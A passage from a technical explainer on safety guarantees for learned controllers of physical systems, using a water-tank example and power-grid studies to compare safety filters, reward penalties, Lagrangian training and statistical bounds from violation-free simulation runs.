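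A filter that uses the invariant set from the previous section would have intervened at 2.1 m. This filter also calculates only one step ahead, but it checks the next state against the invariant set instead of the limits alone. The lowest safe level with the pump off is 2.0 m, so the filter rejects a command that could leave the tank at 1.6 m with the pump off. It accepts a setting of 0.1 m, which leaves at least 1.7 m, because the lowest safe level for that setting is 1.6 m.

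A longer look-ahead also works, if it is long enough. From 2.4 m at maximum demand, an hour with the pump off followed by the fastest possible increase gives hourly levels of 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 m. A four-hour check would accept the command to switch the pump off, and a five-hour check would reject it. After five hours the pump can match any permitted demand, so a longer check adds nothing for this tank. For a power grid, how far ahead to check is much harder to work out. Predictive filters therefore usually require the predicted path to end in an invariant set, which Krasowski and colleagues call the safe terminal set. With that condition, a short look-ahead is still sound, although it may reject some safe commands.

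### When the filter finds no safe action

In the example above, the one-step filter leaves the system at 1.2 m with the pump at 0.1 m. Staying safe then requires a pump setting of at least 0.3 m, but the pump can reach at most 0.2 m. The set of safe actions is therefore empty, so the projection problem has no solution.

The induction proof rules out an empty set of safe actions for a tank that starts in the invariant set and meets every assumption. If the set is empty in operation, one of these conditions has failed. Demand may have exceeded 0.5 m, or the tank may have started outside the invariant set. Rounding errors can also empty the set. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors made their projection problems infeasible in practice, and partly for this reason they advise against projection unless a project already has a suitable formulation. Keeping the level at or above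 1.05 m when possible provides a margin, so that a millimetre error does not leave the filter without a safe action.

Many engineers avoid the problem with a slack variable ε, an amount by which the limit may give way at a price. For the lower limit of the tank with the free pump, the filter would solve

minimise ½(ũ − u)² + ½ρε², subject to ũ ≥ 1.5 − h − ε and ε ≥ 0,

where ρ sets the price. This problem always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe even when a safe action exists. At 1.2 m, with a proposed 0.1 m and ρ = 9, the best compromise is a setting of 0.28 m, and maximum demand then takes the level to 0.98 m. The filter has broken the limit by 2 cm although it could have pumped 0.3 m. Raising ρ makes the gap smaller but never closes it, because a very small ε costs almost nothing.

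A penalty proportional to ε avoids this. If the filter adds ρε instead of ½ρε², any ρ of at least 0.5 makes it choose exactly 0.3 m, and the same ρ works at every level of this tank. The filter then allows a positive ε only when no safe setting exists. The pump should still run as hard as it can in that case, but the guarantee does not hold for that hour. A solver may report "solved" whether or not ε is zero, so the software should record every step with a positive ε as a failure of the filter.

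A solver can also run out of time. The tank's filter has an hour to find a setting, but a filter for grid voltage may have seconds or less. The programmer has to decide in advance what happens if the solver doesn't finish, and the obvious defaults are unsafe. Letting the network's command through removes the filter when it is needed. Holding the last setting, say 0.1 m at a level of 1.2 m, takes the tank down to 0.8 m. Even doing nothing needs the same proof as any other action.

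A sound design has a verified action ready before the solver starts. In the predictive filter that Krasowski and colleagues describe, each successful calculation produces a sequence of actions that ends in the safe terminal set. If the next calculation fails, the filter continues the old sequence until it finds a new one or the plant reaches the terminal set. This works as long as the old sequence allowed for every permitted disturbance. A proven backup controller can also supply the verified action, and it takes very little time to compute.

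### When the measurements are wrong

Like the proof, the filter has to allow for every level consistent with the sensor reading. If the reading can be off by up to 0.1 m, the lowest safe setting at a reading of 1.2 m rises from 0.3 to 0.4 m. This tank always has a safe setting even with that error, so the guarantee still holds.

No safety margin protects the tank if its level sensor is stuck at 3 m. Every pump setting from 0 to 0.6 m is safe at that level, so the filter accepts whatever the network proposes. If the tank really starts at 3 m and the network keeps pumping in 0.1 m each hour while the town draws 0.5 m, the water falls below its limit in the sixth hour without the filter intervening.

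Some filters include a check on the model. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer, who add a monitor that compares each observed change in the plant with the changes the model permits. In the tank example, the level should change by u − 0.5 to u − 0.1 in an hour. If the pump is off and the reading does not fall, the monitor raises an alarm. But when the pump adds 0.1 to 0.5 m, an unchanged reading is consistent with the model, because demand might have equalled supply. The stuck sensor in the example would therefore pass this check every hour. The utility would need a second sensor or a flow meter to detect the fault.

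### Filters on energy systems

Krasowski and colleagues' survey lists six studies of provably safe learning for power systems. All six used detailed simulators, and none was an experiment on physical equipment.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2022) uses a 9-bus test grid. Its method keeps the grid's state inside an invariant set computed beforehand, so it needs to look only one step ahead. Markgraf and colleagues describe the method as mapping unsafe actions into the interior of the safe set. This avoids solving a projection problem at every step and keeps actions away from the set's edge. The guarantee is proven for the grid model, and the simulation can only test how well the controller performs within that model.

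Another study, by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), covers multi-energy systems, which manage electricity and heat together. It enforces constraints by checking each action against functions that the designers know in advance. The study compares replacing unsafe actions with those of a backup controller and replacing them with random safe actions. As Krasowski and colleagues summarise it, both methods initially performed better than a learner without a filter, and the backup controller did better than random replacement. Constraint satisfaction depends on the known functions, while the ranking of the two methods is a test result. That ranking also differs from what the quadrotor results might suggest, since random replacement did well there.

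*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024), a software tool, automatically derives a predictive filter from a model of a power system. The case study is a house with solar panels and a battery. The filter keeps the battery's charge between its minimum and maximum and looks 12 hours ahead in hourly steps. The table gives the electricity cost over five test weeks and the average number of hours per week, out of 168, in which the filter had to act. All the learned controllers ran with a filter during these weeks, including the one trained without one.

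| Controller | Cost (€) | Interventions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller, not learned | 18.55 | 0 |
| Trained without filter, constant penalty | 22.78 | 2.96 |
| Trained with projection, no penalty | 24.50 | 2.32 |
| Trained with projection, constant penalty | 26.96 | 0.08 |
| Trained with replacement, constant penalty | 26.57 | 0.12 |

The learned controller with the lowest cost was trained without the filter, and it still cost 23% more than the optimal controller. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that training without the filter let it explore more freely, but they call for further experiments. Adding a penalty when training with the filter made interventions rare but raised the cost, possibly because the controller used less of the battery's capacity.

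The charge limits are proven to hold, given the battery model. They are easy to guarantee because a battery, like the tank with the free pump, can stay at roughly the same level from any permitted charge, so even a one-hour look-ahead would probably have been enough. The case study assumes perfect forecasts of solar output and household demand, so it does not test the part of the filter that handles uncertainty. That part needs guaranteed bounds on the forecast errors, which the tool calculates by default from true future values that no operator has.

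*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the controller can switch transmission lines off and no line may exceed its thermal limit, a loading of 1. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed 0.98. According to the paper's appendix, the filter then replaces the rejected action with no action, but the main text describes a search for the nearest safe action.

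In the stress test, Malik forced a line out of service on a small grid and let each controller run for up to 200 steps. The table shows averages over 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter helped the learned controller survive three times as long, but an average peak of 1.14 means that lines exceeded their limit in at least some of the filtered episodes. This can happen because the simulated step leaves out disturbances such as a line outage, the filter allows "do nothing" without checking it separately, and an action that passes for one step may lead to an overload later. Malik acknowledges the one-step limitation and suggests longer predictions as future work.

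Malik nevertheless describes safety as "independent of policy quality or training distribution", which the paper's own results contradict. Behind the filter, peak loading was 0.85 with the two-level controller, which chooses from a predefined set of switching actions, and 1.14 with the simpler controller. The filter rejected only one of the two-level controller's actions in every four episodes, so the good result comes mostly from the controller. That result was measured over 20 test episodes and is not supported by a proof. Malik also tested random actions behind the filter on the same grid without forced outages, and they lasted 102 steps on average. Behind a filter with a proven invariant set, random actions would have respected the limit for all 200 steps.

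## Does a large enough penalty amount to a guarantee?

Many learned controllers run without a filter. Their designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the plant breaks a limit, and rely on training to teach the controller to stay within the limits. This takes a line or two of code and doesn't require an invariant set. Under strict conditions, it is enough to keep a plant within its limits forever.

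### Writing a limit into the reward

For the tank, let the reward r be the hour's electricity bill in euros with a minus sign. Let the cost c be 1 for an hour that ends with the level outside 1 to 5 m, and 0 for any other hour. With a fixed penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (r(t) − λ·c(t)) ], summed over the run,

where the designer chooses the weight λ before training starts. If λ is 1,000, a bad hour counts as much as €1,000 of electricity.

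A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and cost apart. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, use this form for a set of five simulated power-system tasks:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J_r is the expected total reward of a run, J_c is its expected total cost and b is the budget. Nobody has to decide what a bad hour is worth in euros, but somebody has to decide how many bad hours to allow.

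Suppose the budget is an average of 0.01 violations per run. A controller that has one violation in one of every hundred runs meets it exactly. For a tank with one run per day, that is three or four days with a violation each year. Meeting the budget does mean that at least 99% of runs are free of violations, because every bad run adds at least one violation to the count. Pan and colleagues discount the costs as well as the rewards, which loosens this bound a little. With γ = 0.99, a violation in the 24th hour counts as only 0.79, so a budget of 0.01 allows such a violation in 1.26% of runs.

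The Lagrangian method turns the CMDP back into a problem with a penalty, but adjusts the weight during training. It works with the function

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the average cost Ĵ_c in the latest training runs, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ĵ_c − b)), where η is a step size.

With λ = 50, η = 100 and b = 0.01, λ rises to 52 if 30 of the latest 1,000 runs had one violation each, and falls to 49 if no run had a violation. A controller that stays within its limits therefore faces a smaller penalty in the next round, and λ keeps falling until violations return or it reaches zero. The method is designed this way because a controller that is well under budget may be giving up reward.

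With a budget of zero, λ can only rise or stay the same. Pan and colleagues also give a stricter constraint, which requires the probability of any positive cost to be zero at every step. Because their costs are never negative, an expected budget of zero requires the same thing. The zero-budget CMDP therefore has the right goal, but whether training reaches it is an open question.

### When a penalty is enough

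Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can by itself guarantee that an optimal controller is safe. In their set-up, the controller receives a one-off penalty p if the plant fails. They show that above some finite threshold for p, every optimal controller avoids failure forever from every state in the viability kernel (the states from which failure can be avoided at all). These controllers also earn as much reward as any safe controller can, however far p exceeds the threshold. A controller with a safety filter often cannot earn as much, because the filter may reject safe actions.

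The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The plant is deterministic, so the state and the action fix the next state.
- The reward is bounded.
- The plant starts in the viability kernel.
- A plant that has left the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, whatever the controller does.
- The controller is exactly optimal for the penalised reward.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large such a penalty has to be. Their rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a plant that breaks a limit stays in that state and earns −C at every later step. Call an action unsafe if no later action can prevent a violation, and suppose that the violation then comes within H steps. At best, the controller earns r_max for H steps and pays C from then on, so the return of an unsafe action is at most

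r_max·(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) − C·(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = [r_max·(1 − γᴴ) − C·γᴴ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the controller can stay within the limits forever. It then earns at least r_min at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore always scores higher if

r_max·(1 − γᴴ) − C·γᴴ < r_min, which rearranges to C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The penalty C applies at every step after the violation, so the last column shows the equivalent one-off penalty, C/(1 − γ).

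| Steps from unsafe action to violation (H) | C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The bound grows quickly because the controller collects rewards for H steps before it incurs the penalty, and discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps. After 500 steps, a penalty counts for 0.7% of its undiscounted value.

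The first row applies to the tank with the slow pump if demand is fixed at 0.5 m an hour. If the level is 2.4 m and the pump is off, leaving it off for one more hour makes a violation unavoidable, and the violation comes after five hours. A one-off penalty of slightly more than five times the best hourly reward is then enough. If the same controller acted every minute and γ stayed at 0.99, those five hours would be about 300 steps, and the penalty would need to be about 1,900 times the best reward per step. A designer who changes the time step without changing γ may therefore lose the guarantee.

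Changing the reward can have the same effect. In a numerical example, Massiani and colleagues control a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the reward is for being near the target at any speed, the penalty has to be at least 111. If the reward subtracts points for speed and thrust, it has to be at least 136. They give a formula for a sufficient penalty but acknowledge that its inputs are often hard to obtain.

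Penalties have also worked well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods outperformed algorithms built specifically for constrained problems and found useful controllers that met their constraints.

### Chance makes small risks worth taking

Real plants have disturbances, and the proof does not cover them. Suppose that delaying the pump until electricity is cheap saves €5 per run but carries a 0.001 chance of a violation. With a penalty of €1,000, the expected penalty is €1, so the optimal controller delays the pump for an expected gain of €4 per run. A penalty above €5,000 would make the delay unprofitable, but if the chance of a violation were 0.0001, the delay would remain profitable until the penalty reached €50,000.

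A larger penalty does reduce the risk that an optimal controller takes, and a short calculation shows by how much. Leave discounting aside, and suppose that some controller never breaks the limit and that no other controller saves more than €5 per run compared with it. A controller that has a violation in a share P of its runs pays at least p·P in penalties on average. If that came to more than €5, it would score worse than the safe controller and could not be optimal. Therefore

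P ≤ 5/p.

An optimal controller breaks the limit in at most five runs in a thousand when the penalty is €1,000, and in at most five in a million when it is €1 million. Many operators would accept the lower rate.

This calculation requires a controller that never breaks the limit, and sometimes none exists. If demand can reach 0.7 m an hour, every controller has some risk of breaking the limit over a long enough period. Massiani and colleagues suggest capping the probability of failure in such cases, and expect that penalties would then make the controller worse at its task.

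They also show that a penalty works poorly when the risk budget is above zero. In their toy problem, the controller chooses between a safe action and a rewarding one that leads to failure, and the best controller within the budget picks the rewarding action 10% of the time. The optimal controller always fails if the penalty is below 10, and never fails but gets no reward if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions score the same, so an algorithm that finds an optimal controller may return the right one, an overcautious one or one that always fails. So even if the Lagrangian method finds the correct multiplier, the resulting controller may exceed the budget.

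### A violation that never occurs in training

The bound P ≤ 5/p also assumes that training finds the optimum. If the controller falls short of the best possible score by an amount e, the bound becomes

P ≤ (5 + e)/p.

This would still be useful if the designer knew e, but finding e requires knowing P first. With a penalty of €1 million, a controller that breaks the limit in one run in a thousand loses €1,000 per run on average, and that loss is part of e. The training score includes the loss only if the violation occurs during training.

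It may well not occur. If a violation happens in one run in 1,000, the probability that 500 independent training runs contain none is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If no violations are recorded during training, the algorithm never subtracts the penalty, so every reward and network update is the same whether the penalty is €10 or €10 million. The Lagrangian method has the same problem, because its measured cost is zero and the penalty weight λ does not rise.

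Training for 5,000 runs reduces the probability of missing the violation to 0.7%, and fast simulators can produce millions of runs. But a rarer violation takes proportionally more runs to find, and the controller keeps changing, so runs from early in training are weak evidence about the mistakes of the final version. More runs also don't help with conditions that the simulator never produces. If the scenario distribution has no heatwaves, training never penalises the controller for emptying the tank during a heatwave.

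Even when a violation does occur, the penalty has to change the network's values for the right states. In a table with a separate value for each state, an algorithm can lower the value of an unsafe state without changing its neighbours. A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so lowering one shifts others. With the slow pump at rest, 2.0 m is safe and 1.9 m is not, and the exact values drop sharply between the two. A network tends to smooth this drop, which makes some unsafe states look acceptable or some safe ones look bad.

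Massiani and colleagues write that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, because values inside and outside the viability kernel are no longer independent. They call it "an important open question" whether a finite penalty makes such controllers safe. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

A gap remains because an algorithm needs the plant's dynamics to work out which action is optimal, and a learned model only approximates them. Thomas and colleagues extend their result to a model that predicts a set of possible next states. If that set always contains the true next state, and some action has a worst-case return of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the action with the highest worst-case return is safe. This is a hard guarantee, and its condition on the model is essentially the definition of a conformant model.

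Their working algorithm, however, departs from the proof. It predicts the next state with several neural networks, which may all be wrong, and trains on the average of their predictions because training on the worst case worked less well. With a penalty set by the formula and H = 10, the algorithm had far fewer violations on simulated robots than several other safe-learning methods, though Thomas and colleagues do not claim that it had none.

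### Evidence from power grids and industrial plants

Pan and colleagues tested how close a controller trained with a violation budget of zero comes to zero violations. In their transmission task, a single controller decides every half hour which of the 54 generators on a standard 118-bus test grid run and how much each produces. It must keep 186 lines below their thermal limits and have enough generators running to cover demand plus a 5% reserve. They trained one controller on operating cost alone with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and another using a Lagrangian version of PPO with a budget of zero for both overloads and reserve shortfalls. Each controller trained for 20 million steps on British demand from 2025, and the main test used demand from early 2026.

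The table compares the learned controllers with two simple rules, one that switches on the cheapest generators first and one that keeps every generator on. The percentages are shares of half-hour steps. For the learned controllers, they are averages over five training runs with 50 test days each.

| Controller | Cost per day (£m) | Reserve shortfall | Line overload | Line overload, line limits cut to 85% | Line overload, demand up 15% |
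|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost only | 1.58 | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest first | 2.89 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 3.50 | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | 4.34 | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The Lagrangian penalty eliminated reserve shortfalls in all the tests, including both stress tests, and cut the share of steps with an overload to 5.9%, a sixth of its previous level. The overloads also became much smaller, with their daily total falling from 248 to 1.8 on the benchmark's scale. Operating cost more than doubled. But a line was still overloaded for almost three half-hour steps a day on average, even though the controller's budget for overloads was zero.

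The training method may not be the only cause of the overloads. Lines overloaded even with every generator on, so some days' overloads may have been unavoidable. If so, no penalty could have made the controller meet the zero-violation constraint.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this ambiguity. Its nine environments cover problems such as running generators, storing electricity, blending fuels and scheduling chemical production. Almost all of the tested versions are deterministic, so a conventional optimisation solver could find the best solution that strictly meets every constraint. Safe solutions therefore existed, and the experiments tested whether the learning algorithms would find them.

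One study tested eight algorithms for constrained learning, four of them Lagrangian, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The most successful, a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization, met the budget in five environments, and the others met it in one to four. A controller can meet this budget and still break constraints, as one with an average cost of 20 does.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to on/off decisions and scheduling rules. A small change in an action can turn a permitted plan into a forbidden one, which makes policy updates unstable and multiplier updates noisy. They also found that costs in training sometimes predicted costs in tests poorly. In the environment where the controller schedules five generators over a day, one Lagrangian algorithm's average cost in tests differed from its cost at the end of training by more than 100, which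 is four times the budget.

Two other tasks in *PowerZooJax* show that the presence or size of a penalty can be a poor guide to a controller's safety. In one, a controller reduces or postpones the demand of six flexible customers on a 33-bus distribution grid. Pan and colleagues trained one version only to reduce electrical losses, and another with a Lagrangian penalty and a zero budget for voltage violations. If each bus outside its limits in each half hour counts as one violation, their reported rates work out to about 4 violations in 250 test days without the penalty and about 208 with it. With no control action, there were about 2,480.

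This is probably partly because cutting demand both reduces losses and supports the voltage, so training the controller to reduce losses also pushed it toward meeting the limits. Pan and colleagues add that violations became rare during training, which left the Lagrangian method with little to learn from. It settled on a cautious policy that intervened less and broke the limits more often, so an engineer who compared only the training objectives would have picked the wrong controller.

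In the other task, controllers jointly operate twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus grid to reduce losses. Versions with voltage penalties of 4 and 8 both had 0.23 steps with a violation per day under higher demand than usual, and their losses under normal demand were identical. Training probably triggered the penalty only rarely, because under normal demand the voltage stayed within its limits even when the devices did nothing. Doubling the penalty would then have had very little effect.

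### When a hard limit becomes a weighted average

Some researchers replace hard limits with penalties on purpose. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, train a controller that reroutes power by switching lines and connections. They start with limits that must hold at every step, on the current in each line and the voltage at each bus. They then argue that such limits give a learning algorithm only a yes-or-no signal, with no hint of which change would help, and replace them with a safety objective:

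J_safe = average over all steps of (α_v × share of buses outside voltage limits + α_l × share of overloaded lines).

The combined objective, J = J_op + κ·J_safe, adds this to the operating objective J_op with a weight κ, and training tries to make J small. This is a reasonable way to train, since reducing overloads from ten lines to two lowers J_safe. But a low J no longer means that every limit holds. Zhang and colleagues set α_v to 0.9 and α_l to 0.1. On their larger test grid, with 118 buses and 186 lines, one line that is overloaded for the entire run adds only 0.1/186, or about 0.0005, to the safety objective. One bus outside its voltage limits adds 14 times as much. An operator might well consider the overloaded line more urgent, and Zhang and colleagues reverse the weights when they evaluate their controllers, using 0.9 for overloads and 0.1 for voltage.

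The method also uses a language model to review low-reward actions and suggest better ones, which a simulator checks before the controller learns from them. In tests on grids with 36 and 118 buses, Zhang and colleagues report higher rewards, longer survival and a lower safety cost than with the methods they compared. These results are evidence of improvement, but they don't establish how often the controller still violates the limits.

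The penalty may also have contributed nothing to the improvement. The algorithm is supposed to penalise the controller when a predicted safety cost exceeds a tolerated level. The printed settings put that level at 1, but the network that predicts the cost can only output values below 1, so the penalty is always zero and the Lagrange multiplier never increases. The code may use different values. If it does not, the improvement came from other parts of the method, such as the language model's suggestions.

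### What a penalty-trained controller may claim

A controller trained with a penalty can be very reliable, and tests of the finished controller can show that. The Lagrangian controller on the transmission grid had no reserve shortfall in 250 test days, and this result would be equally good evidence if Pan and colleagues had trained it some other way. The strength of such evidence depends on the number of runs and the conditions they cover.

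A penalty of any size is evidence of what the designers intended, so it supports only a Level I claim. Saying that a controller was "trained under a zero-violation constraint" also supports only a Level I claim. One controller trained this way still overloaded lines in 5.9% of its steps.

To claim more, a project should stop the training, fix the network's weights and count violations in new runs. The count has to be separate from the reward. A tank controller with an average score of −50 per run may have spent €50 a run on electricity and never broken a limit, or it may have spent €49 on average and broken a limit in one run in 1,000, at a penalty of €1,000. Pan and colleagues have every task report reward and cost separately for this reason.

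To claim that a limit will never be crossed, the project needs a proof about the finished controller or a filter around it. The proof for the two-neuron tank controller would be equally valid if an algorithm had found its weights with a penalty of €1 or €1 million, or with no penalty.

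## What do simulated runs without a violation show?

Suppose a project has trained a tank controller, fixed its weights and simulated 600 new days, and the level stayed between 1 and 5 m on every one. These runs give an upper bound on how often the controller is likely to break a limit, but they don't prove that it never will.

### The bound from clean runs

Let q be the probability that a run drawn from the scenario distribution contains at least one violation. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1%, 600 clean runs in a row would happen only 0.24% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against a q that high. With q = 0.1% they would happen 55% of the time, so the result says little against it. The usual dividing line is the q at which the probability falls to 5%:

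(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 600 clean runs the bound is 0.498%. The table shows how many clean runs each claim needs.

| Claim: violations in at most | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 | 44 |
| 1% of runs | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% of runs | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 4,603 |
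| 0.01% of runs | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Many published tests are much shorter than this. The two-level grid controller that Malik tested behind a filter survived all 20 episodes, which supports a failure probability of at most 14%. Pan and colleagues saw no reserve shortfall in 250 test days, but they divided those days among five separately trained controllers, so the 50 days for each controller support only an upper bound of 5.8%.

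### What "95% confidence" means

A claim such as "at most 0.5% of runs, at 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 0.5% is an upper bound on the controller's violation rate. The 95% describes the test, which is long enough that a controller with a higher violation rate would complete it without a violation at most 5% of the time.

The 95% confidence level limits how often a bad controller passes the test. It is not a 95% probability that a controller that passed is good enough, because that probability also depends on how many of the tested controllers were bad. Suppose 100 controllers each break a limit in slightly more than 1% of runs, and each is tested for 299 runs. About five will pass by luck, and the claim "at most 1%" will be false for all five. If all 100 controllers were perfect instead, all would pass and the claim would be true for every one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues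 (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two meanings of confidence differ radically, although people base decisions on both.

The bound is an upper limit on how often the controller fails, not an estimate. The two-neuron controller provably never takes the model tank outside its limits, but 600 runs without a violation would still give a bound of 0.5%.

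### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs contain a violation, the bound is the largest q that would still produce k or fewer violations at least 5% of the time. It solves

Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the formula for clean runs.

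| Runs with a violation | Bound after 600 runs | Total runs needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.79% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 1.05% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 1.29% | 7,752 |

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) apply this bound to robot controllers in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. The bound can be used without knowing how the simulator works, so it is as valid for a large grid model as for the tank's single equation. They checked it on a simulated walking robot that had to keep its body at a safe height in at least 70% of runs. Their test used ten runs and allowed a false acceptance rate of 20%, so a controller passed only if it failed at most one run. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each of 20 controllers, and those that missed the 70% requirement passed less than 20% of the time.

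Engineers usually retrain a controller after a failed run, and they then have to restart their count of runs without a violation. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had each fault repaired. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor expect further failures only from the second. By the same reasoning, engineers can expect further failures from a retrained network, even if retraining corrected every known fault.

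### How bad a violation could be

In the count, a level of 0.99 m and an empty tank are the same failure. Vincent and colleagues also give bounds on how bad a measured outcome can get, such as the lowest level in a run. The simplest bound uses the worst value in the test. If the lowest level in 299 runs was 1.3 m, we can say with 95% confidence that the level stays at or above 1.3 m in at least 99% of runs. This bound takes no more runs than the pass-or-fail claim and also shows how much margin the controller leaves.

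Bounding an average loss is harder because a very rare run could have a very large loss, so the bound requires a known maximum loss per run. To bound the average loss over the worst 1% of runs at 95% confidence, the method of Vincent and colleagues needs about 15,000 runs before its bound falls below that maximum.

Their bound on the overall average needs fewer runs, but it can be loose. The budget from the first section allows an average of at most 0.24 hours a day outside the limits. After 600 days without a violation, their general formula gives an upper bound of 1.2 hours, which is too high to show that the budget is met. The pass-or-fail bound is tight enough, because it limits violations to at most 0.5% of days. Each of those days has at most 24 hours outside the limits, so the average is at most 0.12 hours a day.

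### Why the run is the unit

The hours of a simulated day are not separate tests, because each one starts from the level that the last one left. Counting all 14,400 hours in the 600 days as separate tests would give a bound of 3/14,400, or 0.02% of hours, and would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The hourly count can give a bound that is far too low for the crude controller, which always pumps 0.3 m. Suppose demand is harmless on most days, but on 0.5% of days a heatwave keeps it at 0.5 m an hour. Starting from 3 m, the level is then below 1 m for the last 14 hours of the day. The tank is therefore outside its limits in 0.29% of all hours, 14 times the hourly bound. Yet a test of 600 days has about a 5% chance of containing no heatwave, which is the risk of error that the daily bound of 0.5% allows for.

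If each whole run counts as one trial, the hours within it can depend on each other in any way. Vincent and colleagues set up their bounds like this too. The claim then covers only runs of that length, so 600 one-day runs without a violation do not show that a controller can run for a month without one. If every simulated day starts at 3 m, the test never covers a day that starts at 1.4 m because the previous one ended there. To cover such days, a project can start its runs from a realistic range of levels or simulate longer runs.

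Daniels and Tudor make the same point about software that keeps state between steps. A 16-bit counter works for 65,535 steps and fails on the next, so a million copies might each run for an hour without revealing the fault. A program that mishandles 29 February could run from March 2016 to February 2020, more than 35,000 hours, without failing.

### What makes runs independent

Daniels and Tudor use these examples to reject treating software runs like coin tosses. They argue that software fails whenever the conditions that caused a failure recur, so it has no constant failure probability. They attribute to Ladkin and Littlewood the opposing view that the conditions themselves arrive unpredictably. A simulator partly settles this dispute, because its runs are independent by construction if it resets the controller and the plant before each run and draws each day's conditions at random. That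 independence doesn't show that the real plant will see the same mix of conditions.

Testers can easily produce runs that aren't independent without noticing. A utility might have 50 recorded days of demand and produce 600 runs by adding a little sensor noise to them. If one kind of demand causes the violations, the 600 runs cover only about 50 demands, and the bound is closer to 6% than to 0.5%. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed is worse, because it repeats the same runs.

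The runs must also come from the distribution named in the claim. An engineer who thinks heatwaves are dangerous can simulate 100 heatwave days, but those runs belong in a separate count. Adding them to 500 ordinary days would give a bound for a town that has a heatwave on one day in six. Dropping runs, such as those in which the simulator crashed, also changes the distribution. If crashes happen mostly when the tank is nearly empty, dropping them removes the runs most likely to include a violation.

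### Choosing the best of 20 controllers

Training is partly random, so projects often train several controllers and keep the best. Suppose 20 controllers each violate a limit in 1% of runs, and each gets a test of 299 runs. A single controller has a 5% chance of a clean test, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The project would pick that controller and report its bound at 95% confidence, although the controller is no better than the others. Vincent and colleagues prove that when each of m bounds holds with confidence 1 − δ, the best-looking bound holds with confidence at least (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 20 controllers at 95%, this is only 36%, and the confidence can fall that low when the controllers are identical. If one controller is far better than the rest, little or no confidence is lost, but the project can't assume this in advance.

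The remedy is to demand more confidence in each bound. If each can be wrong with probability at most 0.05/20 = 0.25%, the chance that any of the 20 is wrong is at most 5%. This holds even if all the controllers face the same simulated days. The number of clean runs needed for a 1% claim then becomes

ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 597,

or about twice 299. It doubles because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared. The number grows slowly, so choosing among 400 controllers would only triple it. A project can also avoid the correction by choosing a controller on one set of runs and testing only the winner on 299 new ones.

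Repeating a failed test until the controller passes is another way of selecting results. A controller that violates a limit in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 runs without a violation, but more than a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests. If a report mentions only the last test, readers can't correct for the earlier ones.

### Using the same runs for design and certification

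Adjusting a controller in response to its test runs is a stronger form of selection. A controller that had memorised 600 demand sequences could pass all 600 and still fail on the next day's sequence, so its clean record would provide no evidence about q.

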